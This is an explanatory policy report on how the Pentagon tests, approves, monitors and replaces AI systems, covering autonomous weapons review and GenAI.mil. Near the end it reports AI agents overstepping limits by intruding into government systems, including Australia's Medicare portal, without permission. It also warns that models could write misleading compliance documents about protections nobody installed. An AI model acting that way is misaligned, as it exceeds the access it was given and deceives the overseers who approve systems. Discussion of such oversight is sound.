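If a supplier delivers a new version each month and testers start afresh each time, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 failure-free trials a year. If an analyst takes ten minutes to check each image, the trials take about 600 hours, which a large programme can manage, but running that many with live aircraft would be impossible.

Testing more versions also makes it more likely that an unreliable one will pass. If each of the 12 versions fails slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, each has nearly a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one passes during the year is then about 46 per cent.

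How much earlier evidence testers can reuse depends on what changed:

- **Only the screen layout changed.** The results for the model still hold, but users need to try the new layout.
- **The model is the same but the camera is new.** The old accuracy figures don't carry over, because the images are different.
- **An agent has the same model but a new tool.** Tests of its old tasks are still useful, but testers have to check what it can now break.
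- **The developer retrained or replaced the model.** Old test cases can reveal lost abilities, but a good score on them doesn't show that the model works on new cases, especially if the developer has seen them.

After a system is retrained, testers can avoid much of the retesting by comparing the new version with the old one. The new version can be wrong only when the old one is also wrong or when the two disagree, so its failure rate can't exceed the old failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the old version completed 2,995 trials without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.1 per cent. Testers then run both versions on 2,995 fresh recorded images, which they don't need to label, and the answers always match. The rate of disagreement is also below 0.1 per cent, so the new version fails less than 0.2 per cent of the time, with at least 90 per cent confidence.

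A retrained model will disagree with the old one on some images. If they disagree on 30 out of 3,000, analysts can examine those 30 to see which version was right. This works only if the testers kept the old version and the recorded images resemble those the system now processes. Comparing versions is harder with a planning assistant, which may word the same advice differently each time.

The department aims to field new models within 30 days of release, which leaves time for an automated comparison but probably not for a new operational test. Programmes could field new models on that schedule for low-risk uses and keep the tested version for targeting until troops have tried the new one.

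### The independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The armed services' own organisations run most operational tests. DOT&E oversees the testing of programmes on its list, judges whether that testing was adequate, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Its staff's careers don't depend on the success of any one programme, the way a programme manager's might.

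On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to drop work that the law doesn't require and to cut its staff. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that in his memo he called some of the office's functions redundant and claimed the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. He also ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could later ask for some of it back.

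GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June, shows the change in authorised civilian positions:

| Division | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
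| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Counts of the office's workforce before the cut vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) lists 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. By any of these counts, the office lost at least half of its civilian positions, and the land warfare division has barely recovered.

DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of the drop is harmless because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, but DOT&E removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that by February the list covered only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track acquisition route, even though the office had received $10.6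 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. Staff told auditors that they now had more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise, and that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. The audit found that the risk of this had increased but did not confirm any cases.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A draft spending bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes $127.4 million for it. Congress hadn't passed a defence spending bill by mid-November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Lawmakers have defended the office before. *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that a House committee saw a growing need for independent testing, especially in cyber and electronic warfare. In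 a nonbinding statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending bill, House and Senate negotiators credited the office with preventing "catastrophic failure" of weapons, according to Capaccio of Bloomberg News.

In its latest annual report, from March 2026, DOT&E says it plans to study how the cuts have affected testers' expertise. The report's chapters on department-wide and Army programmes have no separate entries for Maven or GenAI.mil, so they don't show how well either system works. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) found in August that the office had put its collection of reports behind a military login. An official said that adversaries could use AI to work out American weaknesses from the reports.

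The CDAO also has staffing problems. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that CDAO officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill vacancies while the office was restructuring. It also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April, and that a council meant to help parts of the department share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

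### Learning in use and testing first

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. Troops face danger while they wait for a tool, and a system that arrives after three years of tests may be out of date. Users also encounter situations that testers did not foresee, such as the weather that disrupted one of Maven's algorithms.

Carroll Quade, who leads DOT&E, partly agrees. In the annual report, he says he wants to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use field data from early versions. He also wants developers to build diagnostics into software to reveal problems sooner. This could save money, because a fault costs less to fix before hundreds of units depend on the software.

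Staff in his office raised a different concern about speed, telling the GAO that the services could use rapid acquisition routes to avoid legally required operational and live-fire tests. A company chooses tests that its product is likely to pass, and a programme office with a deadline has little reason to look for harder ones. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the 2025 cuts "reckless and damaging".

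Learning from a system's use in the field depends on people noticing its mistakes. A reader may spot a wrong date in a chatbot's memo, but when a targeting model misses a tank, the system records nothing, and the crew may never learn that the tank was there. Field data will therefore make the model look better than it is. Testers on a test range can count the tanks it missed because they placed every tank themselves.

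For office work, releasing a system early, with a good way to report errors, is probably better. Troops should get a targeting system only after an independent test on cases with known answers, and their experience should then guide the next test. Independent testers could still use a contractor's data if they choose some of the cases themselves and see the failures as well as the successes.

Testers also need to keep access to old results, because without them they would have to start from zero with every new version. DOT&E relies on a data repository managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. The GAO asked whether the department should develop its own. It also asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programmes.

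## Reviewing autonomous weapons and the role of human judgment

Some weapons that choose their own targets need approval twice from three senior Pentagon officials, in addition to the usual testing. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, whether or not they are meant to kill. It doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or anything that isn't a weapon system.

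### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, so a very sophisticated missile can belong in the least autonomous category.

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Their software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide the missile.
- **Autonomous weapons** can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator.
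- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapons** are autonomous weapons that a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage.

A specific target group has to be a discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, and not all tanks of a given model. A soldier who directs a missile to attack six particular tanks has therefore selected the targets, while one who directs it to attack any tank of a given model has left the selection to the missile.

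US policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The policy doesn't prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It also doesn't require manual control or a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target, though many people believe it does. A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without approving each target it hits.

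The directive does set some firmer limits. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch its functions on and off.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of use don't need the senior officials' approval:

1. semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
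2. supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
3. supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second and third exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. A gun that automatically shoots down rockets aimed at a base is exempt, but the Army would need approval from the senior review to set the same gun to select and fire on people approaching the fence. Commanders also need that approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption.

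Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and a legal review. Under the directive, the acquisition office must also require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

### The two senior reviews

The first review comes before formal development, when changing the design is still fairly cheap. The second comes before fielding, which includes putting a prototype into operational use.

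| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
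| Bystanders and limits | The design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets and keep attacks within the intended time and area | Operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and can't do |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Tests | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
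| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

All three officials have to approve at each stage. A working group advises them and includes members from the policy, legal, AI and testing offices. The group can also advise a programme on whether its weapon needs the review.

The directive doesn't specify how reliable a weapon has to be. The evidence must be strong enough for the potential consequences of an "unintended engagement", an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator didn't mean to target. Reducing failures means lowering the risk to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The research and engineering office is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, but the directive contains none, so officials could accept a weapon that picks the wrong target once in 100 attacks and their successors could insist on once in 1,000.

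When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers have to check that the changes haven't weakened critical safety features. They also have to look for new "operating states", such as a search mode the old version lacked. The test office DOT&E, much smaller since the 2025 cuts, decides how much more testing each new state needs.

The legal review applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including modifications. The armed services must ensure that each weapon's intended use is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. The department's general counsel coordinates the reviews for weapons referred to the senior officials. After a weapon passes, a commander still has to judge whether each attack is lawful.

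### Waivers and notices to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause sets no time limit, and it doesn't mention the other parts of the directive that also require testing and legal review of the weapon. On a plain reading, a waiver therefore removes the need for the three officials' approval but leaves those duties in place.

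U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days of granting it. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Troops could use the weapon before the committees hear about it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the notice.

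According to the Congressional Research Service, two earlier laws require the Defense Department to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, with reasons, and to report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added legal reviews to that report. It also requires the department to keep reporting waivers under any successor to Directive 3000.09. But if a successor dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report, and Congress would learn only of the change in policy.

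### A loitering munition with a new targeting mode

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In an invented example, the Army has one that sends video to an operator, who picks each target. That makes it semi-autonomous, so it has never had a senior review. The manufacturer now offers a second mode, in which the operator draws a box on a map and chooses "mobile air-defence radar" as the target type. The munition then finds and attacks one by itself, even if jamming cuts its radio link.

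1. **The programme office classifies the new mode.** The operator has chosen a type of vehicle, which isn't a specific target group. The mode is therefore autonomous, and so is the weapon, even though the old mode is still there.
2. **It looks for an exemption.** A radar is materiel, but the munition goes out to attack it and isn't defending anything nearby, so no exemption applies.
3. **It checks for an earlier approval.** There isn't one, because the original munition never needed it.
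4. **The three officials hold the first review.** The Army has to show how the operator sets the area and time limit, what the munition does when time runs out, and how it avoids civilian vehicles. A preliminary legal review goes with the request.
5. **The Army builds and tests the mode.** Soldiers use it against decoys and jamming. Engineers show that they can quickly correct the software if it starts choosing the wrong targets.
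6. **The three officials hold the second review**, with the acquisition under secretary in place of the one for research and engineering. The legal review is now complete.
7. **The Army monitors the munition in use.** If it later wants to add supply trucks to the target list, the change will probably be large enough to need both reviews again.

The size and location of the box matter as much as the recognition software. Suppose the box contains one radar. The software always recognises it, but also mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a radar. The munition examines vehicles in random order and strikes the first match. In a desert with ten trucks, it hits the radar about 98 per cent of the time. On the edge of a town with 400 trucks, it hits the radar only about 43 per cent of the time and otherwise hits a truck. An approval based on desert tests shouldn't cover the town, and the directive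 requires a new review when the intended environment differs substantially from the approved one.

The Army could avoid the senior review by having the operator choose a particular convoy that another drone has just filmed. The directive treats a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if procedures maximise the chance that its sensor will see only the chosen targets. That label would be reasonable if the munition arrived two minutes later and searched a short stretch of road. If it arrived an hour later and searched 20 square kilometres, the operator would in practice have chosen a type of vehicle again. The Army's lawyers and the working group would need to know the search area and the delay to tell the two cases apart.

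### The revision due in September 2026

NSPM-11 set a September 3 deadline for revising the directive, but the department doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December. It could have finished one without releasing it, since the law requires it to notify Congress but not the public. A programme office should therefore ask the policy under secretary's staff which version is in force before relying on the steps above.

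The department already revised a related document, its doctrine on choosing targets, in April without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's new chapter on the future. The chapter describes an expected move from current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It also suggests that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

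Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that starts an attack while a person watches is operator-supervised and autonomous, so it would require the senior review for any use that isn't exempt. The doctrine describes a future way of operating and doesn't approve any weapon. But if commanders plan to operate this way, they will want a directive that makes it easier. The doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

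A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. If this is accurate, it is the department's current practice, which the directive would allow it to change.

### When a person approves what software has chosen

The directive mostly doesn't apply to decision-support systems such as Maven, which leave the decision to a person. Software that only analyses and recommends can fall outside it because it isn't a weapon system. Even if the department counted the software as part of a weapon, the weapon would usually be semi-autonomous and so wouldn't need senior review, because the definition lets software identify and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects them.

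The directive doesn't specify how much time the operator must have or what the operator must know. If Maven performs as the Army hopes, an analyst would have 72 seconds per target. That is enough time to look at the picture the software has marked, but finding out from another source who is in the building would usually take longer. If the software has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier and the analyst sees only the same blurred image, the analyst's approval adds little protection.

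Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust a system more than they should. However, the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes, so trained soldiers may behave differently.

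One well-documented wartime case predates today's AI. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British military inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The crew relied too much on the software, but with no signal from the jet and so little time, more sceptical operators might also have fired.

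Evidence from current operations is much harder to interpret. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon is investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg doesn't say that AI contributed. To find out whether it did, investigators would need a record of what the software recommended, what else the people who approved the strike could see, and how long they took to decide.

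A command could measure over-reliance before a war by inserting false targets into exercises. In a hypothetical exercise, operators with one minute and one image might approve 30 of 100 false targets, while those with five minutes and a second source approve five. The command would then know how much the extra time and second source reduce mistaken approvals. It could limit approvals per hour for strikes near civilians and allow a faster pace against, for example, ships at sea.

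### Changing the definition or updating it

One proposal for closing the gap is to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that links sensing to firing. The best argument for this is that such software can strongly influence who dies, even if a person clicks "approve". In a senior review, the department would have to examine the whole chain from sensing to firing, including how much time people have to decide.

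A wide definition would also cover much ordinary equipment, because fire-control computers have long linked radars to guns. Any of Maven's 90-day development cycles that substantially changed the algorithms could require two more reviews by senior officials. The three officials would either delay useful fixes or start approving updates without reading them, which is the same problem the review is supposed to prevent among operators.

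In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update but warns that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive's wording leaves room for that disagreement. It defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". When Maven marks a truck and recommends a missile, the software has arguably identified the target, but the department treats the person who accepts the recommendation as having selected it.

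An update could settle this by stating that an operator counts as selecting a target only if they have enough time and independent information to reject it. The department could then require tests of decision-support software under those conditions without sending every version to three senior officials. This seems more practical than the wide definition because it addresses the weak point. The update would need to set numbers for each kind of mission, though, or "enough time" would become as flexible as "appropriate".

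### The Senate's text for the 2027 defence act

Congress could also write limits into law, so that a new directive couldn't remove them. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. Most of the text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and parts come from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Republican majority accepted the text.

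The draft would write the existing review process into law. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the text would also define human judgment more closely:

| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Required only for some exemptions | Systems must allow human supervision and give controllers adequate monitoring data |
| Stopping an attack | Clear procedures to switch functions off; the weapon stops or asks when it can't stay within its limits | Means of intervention or termination, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
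| Records | People must be able to audit the technology and its data | Systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Incidents | Each programme monitors its own weapon | A repository covers failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | AI and autonomy may not decide to launch or detonate one |

The records would help most with decision-support systems, because investigators could see what a person had approved and on what basis. Near misses are also worth studying because they are more common than disasters, but a unit has to notice them and be willing to report them.

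The supervision rule could conflict with the loitering munition's new mode, which is meant to work when jamming cuts the radio link, because nobody can watch or stop a munition they can't contact. If the final law required only that the system allow supervision while the link works, the Army could keep the mode. If it required that an operator be able to intervene throughout, the munition would have to abandon its attack whenever it lost contact, and an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. The drafters should state which requirement they intend.

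The nuclear ban would stop a machine from deciding to launch, but the committee didn't include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. A president could therefore still choose from a list of targets that software had prepared.

The committee's text urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the committee isn't trying to slow them down in general. The full bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), would create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill would also direct the department to prepare for AI agents "at scale and speed".

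None of this is law yet. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version by 216 to 212 on July 22, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's bill. Staff from both chambers began negotiating a joint text in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that the act will eventually pass but lists total spending and the war with Iran as major obstacles.

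On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a vote on a large bill that might include the defence act. The two parties were still negotiating, and Thune said the text might come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Until Congress passes a final text, negotiators can still change or drop the committee's proposed rules on supervision, records and nuclear launch. The duty to report waivers is already law and doesn't depend on the outcome.

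## Operating, monitoring and replacing systems on government networks

Before staff can use a tested system on a government network, an official has to sign an authority to operate, accepting the security risk of running that system with particular data. The office that runs the system then has to monitor it and be ready to replace it. Replacement can be hard, as the Department of Defense found when it removed Claude from its classified networks in 2026.

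### How a model gets onto a network

Commercial models usually run in a company's cloud, so approval starts with the cloud service. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an independent assessor checks a cloud service against federal security requirements, and civilian agencies can reuse the results. ExecutiveGov reported in June that a new version, FedRAMP 20x, had gone live and would eventually replace the existing process.

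The Department of Defense builds on FedRAMP but sets stricter requirements as data becomes more sensitive:

| Impact Level | Data |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-risk information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems |
| 6 | Secret information |
| 7 | In common usage, classified information above secret |

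A model reaches a military network in roughly five steps:

1. The Defense Information Systems Agency examines the cloud service and provisionally authorises it for one level.
2. The office that wants the model connects it to user accounts, data and other software, and documents how it protects each part.
3. Assessors test the protections and list the remaining weaknesses.
4. The authorising official accepts the risk, refuses it, or accepts it with conditions and an end date.
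5. The office monitors the system and returns to the official after any significant change.

When one office has tested a system, another can often accept its evidence instead of repeating the work. Officials call this reciprocity. If the Air Force has shown that a cloud service encrypts its data properly, the Navy gains little by testing the encryption again. But the Navy still has to check its own connections to the service and read the conditions on the Air Force's approval. If the Air Force approved a chatbot only for documents that users upload, its approval doesn't cover a Navy version that can search everyone's email.

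The department is trying to speed up the paperwork with AI agents. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type long documents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). That could shorten waits like the one for ChatGPT. But a language model can write a convincing description of a protection that nobody has installed, so assessors would have to test the system as well as read the documents.

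These checks cover who can get into a system, how it protects data, how quickly its owners fix flaws and whether they can recover from an attack. Like the Impact Levels, they don't show whether the system gives correct answers or suits the job.

They can also miss sensitive information that the model itself produces. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A system has permission to read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans. Somebody asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system combines the four sources into a list of military weaknesses. Broadcom sells security products, but the problem is real. The authorising official should ask what the model could infer from all the data together and keep some of the sources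 apart if those inferences would be too sensitive for the network.

### GenAI.mil's first year

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which was open to anyone with a military access card on the unclassified network (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers that day, and some staff suspected a hack or a security test. Staff could use Gemini to draft documents, do research, analyse satellite images and check computer code. Hegseth told them all to work it into their routines immediately.

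The War Department added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI system options alongside Gemini on August 31, 2026. Lopez wrote in the department's own account, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing the models' answers helps when they disagree, but models that agree may still all be wrong because they learned from much of the same text.

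GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million between its launch and mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*), and had almost 1.7 million in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, but an official had described an earlier count of 1.1 million to DefenseScoop as "unique users", which would include someone who logged in once in December and never again. The later totals probably also count unique users.

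Counts of agents are even less consistent. The department had 100,000 by April according to DefenseScoop (2026), hundreds of thousands by May according to Edwards, and "more than 100,000" in July according to Stanley. A Google-sponsored page, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, gives a figure of more than half a million. Some of these figures may include agents that people built and abandoned. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, reports about 25,000 agent sessions a day. If there are 100,000 agents, each averages one session every four days.

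Staff reactions have been mixed. An infantry corporal used the platform to write standard procedures for his company and said it covered points he hadn't considered. A reservist got acceptable 60-day training plans, but they lacked the military's own terms. Others complained in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) that the platform could do less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot it was replacing, and that nobody had explained who could see their prompts or how long the system kept them.

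Some of the limits remained in September. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or other software, or to build agents. A commentary in DefenseScoop helps to explain the complaint about agents, which seems odd given the department's totals. The platform's agents could use only public sources and uploaded files, so they couldn't search email or shared folders. Connecting them to those sources would make them more useful, but an agent that misread an instruction could then do more damage.

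Accounts of the training at launch also differ. The department's launch article pointed to an online course, while staff said a week later that they had received no formal training. Both could be true if the course was optional. One defence official said that Gemini drew on stored web pages by default and that the average user wouldn't know to look for the setting that turned this off. A ten-minute lesson could have taught users about the setting. By August the department offered free live and on-demand training for all three products.

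The department mostly reports time saved. Emil Michael said that the time needed to draft a report to Congress had fallen from 200 hours to five, according to Hale. An agent built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. Constantin found no published error rates. The five-hour report would still save 175 hours if it needed 20 hours of checking, but if nobody checks it, Congress may be making decisions based on invented facts. One manager told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to the manager. Also requiring them to verify the result would do more for its quality.

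### Classification, where errors run both ways

The October classification pilot uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. The department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, which are the first decisions that a piece of information needs protection. Their outdated tools lead to frequent errors, according to an Air Force notice. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that ACME could eventually become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all those decisions.

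If the tool marks a secret as unclassified, an enemy may learn about a weapon or a plan. If it marks harmless information as secret, allies and troops may not get information they need. Making the tool more cautious reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

If ACME processes the whole backlog and wrongly clears one page in 10,000, it will expose 14,000 pages. If it wrongly withholds one page in 20, as many as 7 million harmless pages will stay secret. (Both rates are illustrative.) A single accuracy score wouldn't show how many errors were of each kind, and wrongly clearing a page is harder to fix. Officials can release a withheld page later, but they can't make a page secret again once an enemy has read it.

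A page-by-page test would miss some failures. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that an adversary could piece together a secret from many individually harmless documents. He also thought that most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much, which is an argument for starting with routine records. An error in a central reference would be more serious than one on a single page, because staff would copy it into every new document on the subject.

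The pilot should therefore count the two kinds of error separately. Several experienced officials could classify the same sample without seeing ACME's answers or each other's. Their disagreements would show how consistent people are now, which is the baseline ACME has to beat. Testers would also need to know which models ACME uses, which the department didn't immediately say.

### What an operator should record and watch

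An authority to operate describes a system on the day the official signs. To find out what happens afterwards, the operator needs records like these:

| Record | What to watch for |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and settings | Any difference from the version that testers examined |
| Permissions | Access to data or tools that the job doesn't need |
| Tool actions | Commands sent, files changed and attempts that the software blocked |
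| Overrides | How often people reject or correct the output, and why |
| Errors | Wrong outputs, sorted by how much harm they could do |
| Near misses | Mistakes that somebody caught in time |
| Cost | Spending per finished task, including the time people spend checking |

Override rates are easy to misread. If analysts reject 10 per cent of a model's suggestions in January and 1 per cent in June, the model may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking them. The operator can find out which by adding known mistakes to the work and seeing whether the analysts catch them, much like using false targets in an exercise. Complaints also undercount errors, because users report only the mistakes they notice. A monthly check of 300 randomly chosen outputs would give a better estimate of the error rate.

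Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, uses daily checks to decide how much its AI agents may do on their own. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that people reviewed all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command retrains agents when necessary and lets them do more on their own as they perform well. This approach is sensible if the command judges each task separately, because sorting alerts well for six months doesn't show that an agent can safely disconnect a server.

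Officials told the GAO that continuous evaluation and AI pricing were among their main challenges in buying AI. Costs can rise even without new users, because an agent that gets stuck may repeat a paid step for hours. Logs also need protection, since a record of everything staff asked a military chatbot would be very useful to a spy. The operator should limit who can read the logs and tell staff how long they are kept, which would also address one of the early complaints about GenAI.mil.

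### When to suspend a system, and who needs to know

Operators should decide before launch what would make them suspend a system, because they will be under pressure to keep a popular tool running. Good grounds include:

- an agent acts outside its permissions, even if it does no harm;
- information appears on a network that isn't cleared for it;
- the running version doesn't match the approved one;
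- serious errors exceed a limit that officials set in advance;
- the logs stop, so that nobody can tell what the system is doing.

An operator could suspend part of a system without turning everything off, for example by removing an agent's permission to change files but letting it keep reading them. The operator could also go back to the previous version. Suddenly shutting down a targeting system during a battle could endanger troops, so the unit needs another way to work before the operator turns the system off.

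When an AI system fails, the operator should first tell the security team and the authorising official, then the supplier and other offices that run the same system. Users need to know which past outputs to recheck, and from what date. If the system affected decisions about people, the agency has to find those people and correct the decisions. Federal law requires agencies to tell Congress about a major information security incident within seven days. But a wrong answer from a chatbot usually isn't a security incident, so it could do serious harm without triggering that duty. The incident repository in the Senate's draft defence bill would cover more kinds of failure, though only for the systems in its scope.

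Governments also need to hear about AI systems that they don't run. In 2026, developers' agents intruded into government systems, including the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. The agencies hadn't bought the agents for this work, given them permission or accepted the risk.

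Contracts are little help in such cases. The General Services Administration's 72-hour reporting rule binds suppliers under its own contracts, so it wouldn't require a developer to warn a foreign health agency about an agent from the developer's own research. Yet each side needs information from the other, because the developer can see what its agent did and the agency knows what data was at risk.

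An early, incomplete warning that an AI agent has intruded on a government system is more useful than a full report that comes too late. If a portal keeps its access logs for 30 days and the developer investigates for 40 days before telling anyone, the agency will have lost its logs of the intrusion. The first notice could give only the times, the systems involved, whether the agent has stopped and whom to call. Other agencies that use the same model should get the warning too, since the model may behave similarly on their networks.

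### Removing Claude from classified networks

For a long time, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Scientific American. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an autonomous agent, and that it had no connection to weapons. That should have made it easier to replace than a system with many tools and permissions.

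After the dispute over usage restrictions, the department ordered its offices on March 5 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 1. Some users delayed, and others prepared to switch back if the two sides settled, according to StratNews Global. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and software developers missed Claude's coding tool, according to WDEZ. In June, with more than half the time gone, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

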